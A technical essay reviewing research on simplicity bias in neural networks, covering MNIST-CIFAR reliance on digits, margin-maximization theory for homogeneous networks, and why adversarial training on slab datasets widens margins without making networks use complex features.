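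Yunis also examined the first layer's weights and found that the two input patterns it responded to most strongly were digit detectors, with little signal in the half that receives the photograph. Training with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not change the outcome. Networks began to use the photograph only when he retrained them repeatedly, each time blocking the directions that earlier rounds had used.

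*Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with fully connected networks on synthetic datasets that contain several noisy $k$-parities. A $k$-parity is a label that depends on whether the number of ones among $k$ chosen bits is odd. The two classes alternate along the sum of those bits, so a $k$-parity is a slab feature with $k+1$ intervals in that direction. The transformers showed a stronger simplicity bias, were less prone to overfitting, and learned better from noisy data. Researchers first valued simplicity bias for benefits of this kind. The paper compares which features the networks learn and does not examine the distance to the decision boundary.

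### Is an ignored feature still represented?

All the tests so far examine a network's output. A network's inner layers could extract information about the photograph that its final layer gives no weight. The randomization test would then indicate complete reliance on the digit, even though the inner layers already contained most of what a better classifier needs.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this possibility. They stacked an MNIST digit (0 or 1) on top of a second image that always determined the label. The second image was another digit (7 or 9), a Fashion-MNIST image of a coat or a dress, or a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 100, 99 or 95 per cent of the training images.

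They trained a ResNet-20 on each version and measured its accuracy separately for the four combinations of top and bottom image. The worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, was 0 per cent when the two images always agreed in training, because the network labelled every mismatched pair by its digit.

The group then froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer, using a balanced set of images in which the top digit carries no information about the label. If the new classifier succeeds, the frozen layers must represent the bottom image in a form that a linear classifier can use. It succeeded on all three datasets at both 99 and 95 per cent agreement, and performed nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom images alone.

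The results with perfect agreement need a baseline, because a network trained only on zeros and ones learns to detect strokes and edges, which may help with other images too. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a network on the top digits alone and fitted the new linear classifier to its features. The worst-group accuracy was 92.5 per cent for the 7s and 9s, 92.1 per cent for the clothing and 61.4 per cent for cars and trucks.

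The network trained on stacked images clearly beat this baseline only on the 7s and 9s, where it reached about 99 per cent. On clothing and on cars and trucks, it did about as well as the baseline. The network therefore seems to represent nothing of the photograph in the original MNIST-CIFAR dataset beyond what any digit detector would pick up.

Their experiment with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gives a more favourable result. A ResNet-50 trained on images in which the background always matched the type of bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images, and 94 per cent when the same birds were shown against plain grey. This result is harder to interpret because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it could recognize many features of birds before it saw the dataset. The experiment shows that later training on a misleading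 dataset need not erase such features.

Other studies of perfectly correlated digits and photographs also found that the network represents the photograph poorly:

- *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports 97.44 per cent accuracy when only the digit is informative and 51.92 per cent when only the photograph is. Reinitializing the last layer and retraining it with the usual loss improved the second figure by less than one point. Adding a penalty that pushes the last layer to preserve all the features it receives improved it by 7.21 points, so the frozen layers did contain a little unused information.
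- Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, used all ten classes of both datasets and a ResNet-18. A linear classifier fitted to its last-layer features, on test images with random pairings, recognized the photographs with at most about 45 per cent accuracy. The same recipe on CIFAR-10 alone gives around 90 per cent, and guessing gives 10. The digits remained readable at about 99 per cent.
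- Yunis trained a linear probe on all the middle layers of five networks together, and it told cars from trucks with 65.1 per cent accuracy. For five networks from later rounds, which relied heavily on the photograph, the figure was 69.3 per cent, give or take 3.9. He cautions that both numbers are probably too high, because the probe is nearly as large as the networks it examines.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that, as training continued, the representation encoded the photographs less strongly but did not lose them. With lightly regularized linear classifiers, accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularization, accuracy did not fall, but the linear classifier needed much larger weights to reach it.

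The results at 95 per cent agreement are hard to reconcile with Noisy LMS-7, where the simple feature is also right 95 per cent of the time. In both cases the simple feature fails on some training examples, and learning the other feature would help the network fit them. The ResNet-20 learned to recognize cars and trucks, but the fully connected networks memorized the exceptions and never learned the slabs. Simplicity bias as extreme as in Noisy LMS-7 is thus not inevitable when a simple, slightly unreliable feature is combined with a complex, reliable one. The two experiments differ in both architecture and complex feature, so they cannot show which matters more. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with SGD on the same 95 per cent version of MNIST-CIFAR, measuring both the network's own predictions and what a retrained last layer can recover.

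A feature that the network represents internally but gives no weight in its output does not affect the margin, because it does not move the decision boundary. Where the network represents the photograph well, training only a new last layer would be enough to make the classifier use it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on mismatched pairs but did not attack them, so their results do not show whether such a classifier also has a larger margin.

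## If gradient descent favours large margins, how can it end with a small one?

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier is trained on separable data with the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, gradient descent ends at the boundary farthest from the data. But networks trained on the slab datasets ended with a boundary much closer to the data than necessary.

The linear result follows from the shape of the loss. No finite score brings the loss to zero, so the weights keep growing after the classifier gets every example right. An example with a large score $q$ then contributes to each step in proportion to $e^{-q}$. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the lower-scoring one contributes about 148 times as much. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence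 the direction of the weight vector, and the vector becomes a weighted sum of them. Among linear classifiers that separate the data, only the one with the largest margin has this property.

### The guarantee for neural networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the score by $c^L$. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Lyu and Li studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assumed that at some point the loss is low enough for every training example to be right. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized output margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and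 Tucker) of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximizing the normalized output margin. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction always converges.

At a KKT point the weights satisfy $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, where each $\lambda_i$ is nonnegative, and is zero for any example whose output margin exceeds 1. For a linear classifier, this is a weighted sum of the examples nearest the decision boundary. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) explains that the problem is convex in the linear case, so every KKT point is the global optimum. For a network the problem is not convex, so a KKT point may not be an optimum, just as a point where the gradient is zero may not be.

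Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow reaches the global optimum of the margin maximization problem in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it can converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum, and on some datasets this happens with positive probability from a random start.

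The failure can occur with two hidden units, one of which grows without limit while the other never changes. In one example, the training points are $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both labelled +1. One unit starts out pointing almost straight up and responds to both points. The other starts out pointing almost straight down, outputs zero on both, and so has zero gradient throughout training. The upward unit ends up pointing along $(0,1)$, which gives a normalized output margin of 0.125 and puts both points 0.25 from the nearest input with a score of zero. Aiming one unit at each point would give a normalized output margin of 0.26 and increase that distance to 1.03. The smaller-margin solution still satisfies the KKT conditions because the downward unit's share of the weights shrinks to zero, and a unit with zero share satisfies them trivially.

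### A large output margin can go with a small distance

Even a global optimum would maximize the output margin, not necessarily the distance to the boundary. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, separates margin maximization over the network's weights from margin maximization over the functions they compute. For fully connected ReLU networks, Lyu and Li note that the normalized output margin is a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ distance. For a given weight norm, a score can change only so fast as the input moves, so a high score at $x$ means that the boundary cannot be very near. Training that raises the output margin therefore raises the lower bound, but the actual distance may be far larger, and another network with a smaller output margin may have a larger distance.

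Gradient descent can end with a small margin on the slab data because the weight norm penalizes bends in the score. In a network with one hidden layer, let the strength of a unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ be $|a|\,\|w\|$. The unit's contribution to the score has a bend where the slope changes by this strength. For given strengths, the squared weight norm is smallest when $|a| = \|w\|$ for every unit, and half of it then equals the sum of the strengths.

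On LMS-5, the rule $f(x) = x_1$ scores at least 0.1 on the correct side. It takes two ReLU units of strength 1 each, for a total strength of 2, because $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. A function that guarantees the same score using a 5-slab coordinate has to move between −0.1 and 0.1 across each of four gaps, and each gap is 0.2 wide. Its slope therefore has to alternate between at least 1 and at most −1, changing by 2 or more three times. This requires a total strength of at least 6, and a 7-slab coordinate requires at least 10.

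If each hidden unit depends on a single coordinate, the strengths add up. Moving strength from the linear coordinate to a slab then lowers the guaranteed score, so the largest normalized output margin comes from using the linear coordinate alone. The network with the fewest linear pieces therefore also needs the smallest weight norm for a given output margin. Its input-space margin is 0.10, although 0.71 is possible. This calculation ignores the bias terms' contribution to the weight norm, and units that depend on several coordinates at once might do better, so the best network on LMS-5 may look different. The calculation does show that gradient descent could maximize the output margin and still leave the boundary close to the data.

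### A theorem about the linear and the slab coordinate

Arguments about the end of training don't explain how a network comes to ignore the slabs in the first place. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about this for LSN, the dataset with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab and $d-2$ coordinates of Gaussian noise. Their network has $k$ hidden ReLU units and no bias terms:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^k v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d w_{ij} x_i\Big)$$

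The output weights $v_j$ are fixed at $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$, and training changes only the hidden weights $w_{ij}$, which start as very small Gaussian random numbers. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is exactly zero once an example's output margin reaches 1. The theorem covers a constant number of steps of mini-batch gradient descent, each on fresh examples. With high probability, the test error is then close to zero and the weights of every hidden unit have these sizes:

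- **Linear coordinate:** close to $2/\sqrt{k}$.
- **Slab coordinate:** at most of order $1/(\sqrt{dk}\,\log d)$, about the size at which it started.
- **Noise coordinates:** a combined length of at most order $1/(\sqrt{k}\,\log d)$.

The linear weight is thus larger than the slab weight by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

The core of the proof is a comparison of two averages. As long as every example still has an output margin below 1, a gradient step adds to the unit's weights

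$$\eta\, v_j \cdot \text{average of } \mathbf{1}\{\text{unit } j \text{ is active on } x\}\; y\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and a unit is active if its weighted sum is positive.

On the linear coordinate, $y x_1 = 1$ for every example, so the average is the share of examples on which the unit is active. At the start, the noise coordinates determine whether a unit is active, and the share is one half. Later, the linear weight makes the unit active on one class and inactive on the other, so the share is still one half. The linear weight therefore grows by about $\eta v_j/2$ at every step.

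On the slab coordinate, $y x_2$ is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The two signs cancel unless the unit is active more often on one side of the slab than on the other. At first, that difference depends on a slab weight that is tiny compared with the noise weights. Soon afterwards, the linear weight makes the unit active on all positive examples or on none, so the difference disappears before the slab weight has had much time to grow.

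Meanwhile the output margin of every example rises by about $\eta/4$ per step. After about $4/\eta$ steps (ten if $\eta = 0.4$), it reaches 1, the loss is zero and training stops. By then the linear weight is $(4/\eta)(\eta v_j/2) = 2v_j$, the size stated in the theorem.

Both coordinates predict the label perfectly. But the slab coordinate $x_2$ does so only through $|x_2|$, and a unit has to respond more strongly to one outer slab than the other before it can pick up any of that signal.

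The result is narrower than the experiments it supports.

- The hinge loss switches off as soon as the network fits the data, so the theorem leaves out the long final phase in which margin maximization takes place.
- It covers one hidden layer with fixed output weights.
- The conditions in the proof hold only for input dimensions above $10^{300}$. Constants in such proofs are often very loose, but the theorem does not literally apply to any dataset that anyone has trained on.
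- The mechanism needs a coordinate that correlates with the label. In MS-(5,7) every coordinate is a symmetric slab, so the same argument does not explain why networks prefer the 5-slab to the 7-slabs.

Besides, ignoring the slab reduces the achievable margin only slightly on LSN, from 1.12 to the 1.00 that the linear coordinate gives alone. For the network in the theorem, ignoring the slab doesn't reduce the margin at all, because that network has no bias terms. Without them, a network that ignores the noise has a score of zero wherever the linear and slab coordinates are both zero, and every negative example is at distance 1 from such a point. Its margin therefore can't exceed 1, however far apart the slabs are.

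### Units choose their directions before the loss falls

Lyu and colleagues (2021) remove several of these restrictions for two-layer networks. They train both layers with the logistic loss and follow gradient flow to its limit. Their networks have no bias terms and use the Leaky ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(z, \alpha z)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero as the ReLU does.

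When the initial weights are tiny, all scores are near zero, so every example counts equally in the gradient and each hidden unit evolves independently of the others. On symmetric data, where every $x$ comes with a $-x$ of the opposite label, the gradient for every unit's weights is parallel to the mean of $y x$ over the dataset. The part of a unit's weights that lies along this mean grows exponentially, and the rest hardly changes. By the time the scores are large enough to affect the loss, every unit points along the mean or directly against it. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this phase lasts and the more exact the alignment.

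The mean of $y x$ also separates the linear coordinate from the slab in the theorem on LSN. On LMS-5, this mean is 0.55 for the linear coordinate and zero for each of the 49 slabs. Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not cover LMS-5, which is not symmetric in their sense, but the initial pull is imbalanced in the same way.

Recent theory describes the same order of events. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) divides training that starts from a small initialization of scale $\rho$ into two phases. The weights first align with the data within a time that doesn't depend on $\rho$, while the loss stays practically constant. The loss falls only after a time proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$. For two-layer ReLU networks, *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes an early phase in which many units align with a few directions. It treats this as a bias towards sparse solutions, since a network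 whose units share a few directions computes a simple function.

### On symmetric data, simplicity and margin agree

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for symmetric, linearly separable data, the two-layer network with the largest normalized output margin is exactly linear, and its boundary is the linear boundary farthest from the data. Gradient flow from a small enough initialization converges to this network with probability $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. With ten units, the probability is 99.8 per cent. The exception is an initialization from which every unit aligns with the mean of $y x$, or every unit aligns against it.

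The reason is that the activation function satisfies $\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = (1+\alpha)z$, which is linear in $z$. For a two-layer network $f$ without bias terms, $\tfrac12(f(x) - f(-x))$ is therefore always linear in $x$. If $f$ classifies $x$ and $-x$ correctly, so does this linear function.

The same argument works for the input-space margin. Suppose $f$ stays correct under every perturbation shorter than $r$ on a symmetric dataset. Then it is correct at $x + \delta$ and at $-x - \delta$ for every such $\delta$, so the linear function is also correct at $x + \delta$. No network of this kind can therefore have a larger input-space margin than the best linear classifier, so extreme simplicity bias does not reduce the margin here.

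A KKT point can have a smaller margin than the best network. Lyu and colleagues give an example with positive points at $(1,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and their mirror images as negative points. The best network has the vertical axis as its boundary, a normalized output margin of 0.25 and an input-space margin of 1. Another KKT point has a V-shaped boundary, a normalized output margin of 0.21 and an input-space margin of 0.63, so the simpler boundary is also the more robust one in this example. Lyu and Li's general theorem allows gradient flow to converge to either network. Showing that it reaches the better one requires analysing the whole training path from small weights.

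The agreement depends on the network having no bias terms. Take positive points at $(0.1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -3)$ and negative points at $(-0.1, -1)$ and $(-0.1, 3)$. The data are symmetric, and the best linear margin is 0.1. A two-layer network with bias terms could separate the classes along the second coordinate, where they alternate, with a margin of 1. The theorem does not apply to such a network, so it does not determine which boundary training would produce.

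### Three extra points are enough to spoil the result

Without symmetry, the network with the largest output margin may be nonlinear, and gradient flow may miss it. Lyu and colleagues prove this for a modification of any linearly separable dataset. Let $w^*$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the best linear boundary and $w_\perp$ a unit vector perpendicular to $w^*$. They add three points, all labelled +1:

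1. $H w^*$, with $H$ large, a point far out on the positive side.
2. $\epsilon w^* + K w_\perp$, with $\epsilon$ small, a point just on the positive side of the boundary and off to one side.
3. $\epsilon w^* - K w_\perp$, its counterpart on the other side.

The two points near the boundary limit every linear classifier to a margin of at most $\epsilon$, because tilting the boundary away from one of them brings it closer to the other. A nonlinear boundary could bend around both. The distant point prevents this because it dominates the mean of $y x$, which makes every unit align with $w^*$ or $-w^*$ in the early phase.

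It also makes one group of units grow faster than the other. Units with a positive output weight respond to the positive points at full strength, and those with a negative output weight respond only at strength $\alpha$. If the distant point dominates and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the positive group grows at about twice the rate. If both groups start with weights of size $10^{-4}$, the negative group has reached only about $10^{-2}$ when the positive group reaches 1, and the gap widens as the initial weights shrink. In the limit, the network behaves like a single unit, $\tfrac12\phi(w^* \cdot x)$, whose boundary is flat. This happens with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$ if the initial weights are small enough, and the resulting network does not have the largest normalized output margin.

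A small example shows how much smaller the margin can be. It starts with one positive point at $(1,0)$ and one negative point at $(-1,0)$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $K = 3$. Training finds a linear classifier with a margin of 0.1, but a two-layer network without bias terms can compute $x_1 + 0.3\,|x_2|$, which has a margin of 0.96.

However, for this example with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the proof's conditions require $H$ to be about 360, which puts the outlier more than a hundred times as far out as any other point. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

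Lyu and colleagues also study a dataset without the added points, adapted from Shah and colleagues. The positive points lie to the right, at heights +1 and −1, and the negative points to the left, at height 0. The classes are therefore linearly separable along the horizontal coordinate, while the vertical one is a 3-slab. If the nearest positive points are much closer to the vertical axis than the negative ones, and there are more positive points, gradient flow again converges to a single unit. Its flat boundary passes close to the nearest positive points, although a second unit would let the boundary bend away from them.

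They trained two-layer networks on three datasets: a symmetric one, the one adapted from Shah and colleagues, and one with three added points. The networks started from a thousandth of the usual initial scale and ended with a flat boundary each time. Flat boundaries did not hurt accuracy on random 50-dimensional data with linear labels. With 10 to 100 training points, the networks' test error stayed within two percentage points of the best linear separator's.

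### Would longer training help?

Shah and colleagues stopped training on LMS-5 and MS-(5,7) when the loss fell below 0.01, but the margin guarantee concerns what happens much later in training. The networks might have moved their boundary away from the data if training had continued.

Any such movement would be slow. At a loss of 0.01, a typical output margin is about 4.6, and doubling it lowers the loss to about 0.0001. In a linear classifier the loss falls roughly as $1/t$, so this doubling takes about a hundred times as long as all the training before it.

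Lyu and Li measured the effect on a convolutional network trained on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data. With a constant learning rate, the normalized output margin kept rising but reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. They also report that $\ell_2$ robustness improved noticeably on both training and test images. Longer training can widen the input-space margin of an ordinary network to some extent.

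Longer training will not necessarily make the network use features it has been ignoring. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues describe the limit of infinite training time, so even unlimited training on the three-point dataset leads to the flat boundary.

More training would not help on LSN either. Without the noise coordinates, the positive examples are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the negative example is $(-1,0)$. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms whose layers are both trainable, a unit of strength 1 that points along $(1,0)$ adds 1 to the score of each positive example, or 2 in total, while one that points straight at either positive example adds only $\sqrt2$ in total. The network with the largest normalized output margin therefore uses only the linear coordinate, so training towards that optimum would not make the network use the slab.

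This changes when the slab is wide, with outer values ±$c$ for $c$ above $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. The network with the largest output margin then aims one unit at each positive example and uses both coordinates. Shah and colleagues say their theorem holds even for a much wider slab, in which case it describes a network that has stopped short of the largest output margin. Their proof uses the hinge loss, so it doesn't show whether the logistic loss and more training time would bring the network closer to that margin.

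Gradient descent does learn additional components over time when they are needed to reduce the remaining error. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) restates a classical result for two-layer linear networks trained with squared error from a small initialization. The network learns the principal components of the data one by one, and a component with singular value $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. Each unlearned component leaves an error that only that component can remove. Classification with several perfect features is different, because the simplest one can fit every label by itself. As it does so, the gradient on every example shrinks, including the part that would have trained the other features. This effect is called gradient starvation.

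Noisy LMS-7 is closer to the squared-error case, since the simple coordinate alone can't predict every label correctly. Even there, Shah and colleagues' networks had not learned the slabs after up to 10 million updates.

These limits also depend on the algorithm. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves a KKT result for steepest descent in any norm, with that norm replacing $\|\theta\|_2$ in the margin problem, so a different norm can favour a different network. Depth matters as well. The proofs that follow training from start to finish cover one hidden layer, while the image networks that ignored the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR have dozens of layers. *Compressive Sensing* says that extending early alignment to deeper ReLU networks is still widely open.

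## How far does adversarial training widen the margin?

The ordinary loss depends only on the scores at the training points, so it controls the distance to the boundary indirectly at best. Adversarial training, one of the most effective known defences against adversarial perturbations, builds that distance into the loss. When Shah and colleagues tried it on two of their datasets, the networks in both cases became much harder to fool but still did not use the complex features.

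### The algorithm

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Each training step has an inner and an outer part.

1. **Inner attack.** For every example in the batch, the algorithm searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and repeats. Shah and colleagues used 40 repetitions.
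2. **Outer update.** The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the perturbed examples in place of the originals.

If the attack always finds the worst perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$ and the network still classifies every training example correctly, then every training point lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. The budget is in effect a target for the margin. If simple features are enough to reach that target, adversarial training does little to make the network learn complex ones.

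### Ten simple slabs and ten complex ones

AdvMS-(5,7) has ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps and ten 7-slabs with wide gaps. Its published $\ell_2$ margins are 0.30 for the 5-slabs alone and about 0.62 for all 20 coordinates. Shah and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 6,000 points for 4,000 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold after every 1,000 passes. With ordinary training on this many points, a network of width 1,000 can learn the 7-slabs perfectly.

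| Units per hidden layer | Budgets with 100% accuracy, with and without attack | Budgets at which training collapsed to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | up to 0.1 | 0.2 and above |
| 1,000 | up to 0.25 | 0.3 and above |

Widening the network to 2,000 units brought no further improvement. The paper's set-up and plots cover widths of 200 and 1,000 units, but the text reports the collapse at 0.3 and the reliance on 5-slabs for networks of width 2,000. Those results most likely belong to width 1,000.

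Where training succeeded, randomizing the 5-slabs lowered accuracy to 50 per cent and randomizing the 7-slabs changed nothing. However, the networks combined many of the 5-slabs. A single 5-slab allows a margin of only 0.05, and the large-deviation approximation used earlier for the finite-sample margins implies that a network needs about seven of the ten to keep all 6,000 training points 0.25 from the boundary. Adversarial training therefore made the networks use several equally simple features together, which raised the margin to at least five times what one allows.

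The successful runs provide little evidence about whether adversarial training can overcome simplicity bias, because the 5-slabs are sufficient at budgets up to 0.25. Testing this requires a budget at which the 5-slabs are not sufficient, and the networks learned nothing at every such budget.

### Simplicity bias or failed optimization?

Shah and colleagues blame the collapse on "optimization-related issues", but they also count it as a failure to overcome simplicity bias, which is a different explanation. A network limited by simplicity bias should rely on the 5-slabs and remain partly robust, whereas the collapsed networks perform at chance even on unperturbed inputs.

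Several facts favour the optimization diagnosis:

- The networks of width 200 collapsed at a budget of 0.2, which the 5-slabs alone can meet. Simplicity bias cannot explain a failure to learn the simple features.
- Size was not the obstacle. A sum of signed distances over all 20 coordinates, weighted by the width of their gaps, needs only about 80 ReLU units and has a margin of 0.5 even in the worst case.
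- On 6,000 points the 5-slabs probably allow a margin of about 0.38, more than the published 0.30. The wider networks then also collapsed at a budget that the simple features could still meet.
- The 7-slabs alone allow a margin of $0.15\sqrt{10} \approx 0.47$. Shah and colleagues write that a classifier robust beyond 0.30 must rely on both kinds of slab, but a network could also have dropped the 5-slabs altogether.

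The shape of the loss suggests why training gets stuck. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a logistic loss of $\ln 2$. Let $m$ be the output margin of an example after the worst perturbation. Since $\ln(1+e^{-m}) \ge \ln 2 - m/2$, a network can get below $\ln 2$ only if the average of $m$ over the data is positive. Without an attack, any function that correlates even slightly with the label can get below $\ln 2$, given the right sign and a small enough scale. Under attack, the function must still correlate with the label after every point undergoes the worst perturbation the budget allows.

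An attacker with a budget of 0.21 can move the two classes of a 5-slab coordinate onto exactly the same distribution, and 0.17 is enough for a 7-slab. A network that has learned only one such coordinate is then no better than one that always outputs zero. At a budget of 0.3, a plain sum of signed distances beats the constant output only when it covers at least five 5-slabs or four 7-slabs. Gradient descent from random weights would therefore have to find several coordinates at once, because learning the first few doesn't lower the loss. At a budget of 0.1, learning one 5-slab already lowers it.

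This account fits the narrow networks' success at 0.1 and their failure at 0.2. It also fits the benefit of width, since a wider network starts with more units that might bend in useful places. The account is still an inference from the definitions of the blocks, because Shah and colleagues do not report how the loss behaved during the failed runs.

### Would a warm-up help?

If the problem is getting started, the network can be allowed to learn something before the attack reaches full strength, either by beginning with ordinary training or by raising the attack budget gradually from zero. A network that already uses all ten 5-slabs no longer faces the barrier just described. Even a rough version of one 7-slab rule immediately increases its margin, because the gain is proportional to the weight placed on the new coordinate, while the extra room for the attacker grows only with the square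 of that weight.

Gradually increasing the budget on AdvMS-(5,7) would distinguish between the two explanations. If the networks started using the 7-slabs once the budget passed the limit of the 5-slabs, the collapse was an optimization problem. If they kept using the 5-slabs and lost robustness, simplicity bias would be the better explanation. Shah and colleagues do not describe such a run.

They did try the opposite starting point under ordinary training. They took a network that classified perfectly by 7-slabs and trained it further on LMS-7, which also has a linear coordinate. The network still relied on the slabs, but much less than before, and began to use the linear coordinate too. When they mixed the starting weights with random ones, with a random share of half or more, only the linear coordinate mattered after training. A network can therefore lose some or all of its reliance on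 complex features once a simpler one becomes available, at least when no attack makes the complex ones useful.

Recent experiments with warm-ups concern datasets on which adversarial training already works. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the first 20 of 100 passes through the data with ordinary training, which cut training time by about 17 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose from 70.2 to 73.0 per cent, while accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, stayed at 36.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, AutoAttack accuracy was slightly lower with the warm-up. Ordinary training for up to 30 per cent of the schedule did no harm, but at 60 per cent robust accuracy fell from 40.1 to 35.1 per cent. In preliminary tests of a gradually increasing attack, clean accuracy often improved, but final robustness showed no consistent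 gain.

A warm-up thus mostly saves time when ordinary adversarial training already works. These results do not show whether it would prevent a run from collapsing.

### The same digit with a wider margin

Shah and colleagues trained three image networks on MNIST-CIFAR, comparing ordinary training with adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adversarial training did not collapse, and the resulting networks classified 99.9 per cent of the unperturbed test images correctly.

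| Network | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy with one half randomized, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 99.1% | 49.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0% | 98.1% | 50.1% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 49.9% |

The paper's label for the last column, "CIFAR10-Randomized", conflicts with its text. According to the text, the networks ignore the photographs, in which case randomizing them should leave accuracy near 100 per cent. Taken literally, the label would instead mean that the networks guess once the photographs carry no information.

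The label is almost certainly wrong, and the column gives accuracy with the digits randomized. It lists the same values, about 50 per cent, for the ordinarily trained networks, which the paper's other experiments show to rely on the digit. If so, the digit decides the predicted class in almost every mismatched pair. The photograph could still shift the scores slightly without a detectable change in accuracy, and Shah and colleagues do not report the distribution of scores for the adversarially trained networks.

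Two networks that both rely on the digit can thus have very different boundaries. The margin that a network loses has two parts:

$$m_{\text{all}} - m = \underbrace{(m_{\text{all}} - m_S)}_{\text{choice of features}} + \underbrace{(m_S - m)}_{\text{placement of the boundary}}$$

Here $m$ is the network's margin, $m_S$ is the largest margin possible with the features it uses, and $m_{\text{all}}$ is the largest margin possible with all features. Simplicity bias, as Shah and colleagues define it, explains only which features the network uses.

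| Dataset and training | $m_{\text{all}}$ | $m_S$ | Margin reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5, ordinary ($\ell_2$) | 0.71 | 0.10 | at most 0.10 |
| AdvMS-(5,7), adversarial ($\ell_2$) | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ordinary ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 0.37 | at least 0.37 | below 0.3 for nearly all images |
| MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 0.37 | at least 0.37 | 0.3 for 98–99% of images |

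On the slab datasets, the networks' choice of features reduces the margin more than their placement of the boundary does. On MNIST-CIFAR, the ordinary networks are fragile at a perturbation budget of 0.3 because of where they place the boundary, and adversarial training removes most of that fragility without changing the feature they use.

A plausible reason is that digits consist mainly of pixels close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 leaves a black pixel below 0.5 and a white one above it, so a network that rounded each pixel before classifying the digit would undo most of the attack, whereas a network that responds in proportion to each pixel adds up hundreds of small changes. Rounding requires extra bends in the score, so a preference for simple functions may also contribute to poor placement of the boundary. The definition by Shah and colleagues does not capture this, because it measures how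 simple a feature is and does not compare boundaries drawn through the same feature.

The robust accuracies come from a PGD attack and may be too high. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks of Wang and colleagues were 96.9 per cent accurate under a 20-step PGD attack but only 48.7 per cent accurate under AutoAttack. Even a drop of that size on MNIST-CIFAR would leave the adversarially trained networks far more robust than the ordinary ones, which fail completely under PGD.

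### Could the photograph have helped?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks fall short of the best possible robust accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR because they ignore the photographs. This is doubtful because an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.3 can make any two photographs identical if they differ by at most 0.6 in every pixel. The attacker can also turn all values between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey and compress the rest into the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

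Experimenters normally use a far smaller perturbation budget for photographs than for handwritten digits. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), for example, uses 0.3 for MNIST but 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10. Robust classification of CIFAR-10 seems hard even with budgets chosen for photographs, since accuracy under AutoAttack was 36 per cent in experiments by Wang and colleagues. That figure is for ten classes, though, and MNIST-CIFAR uses only cars and trucks.

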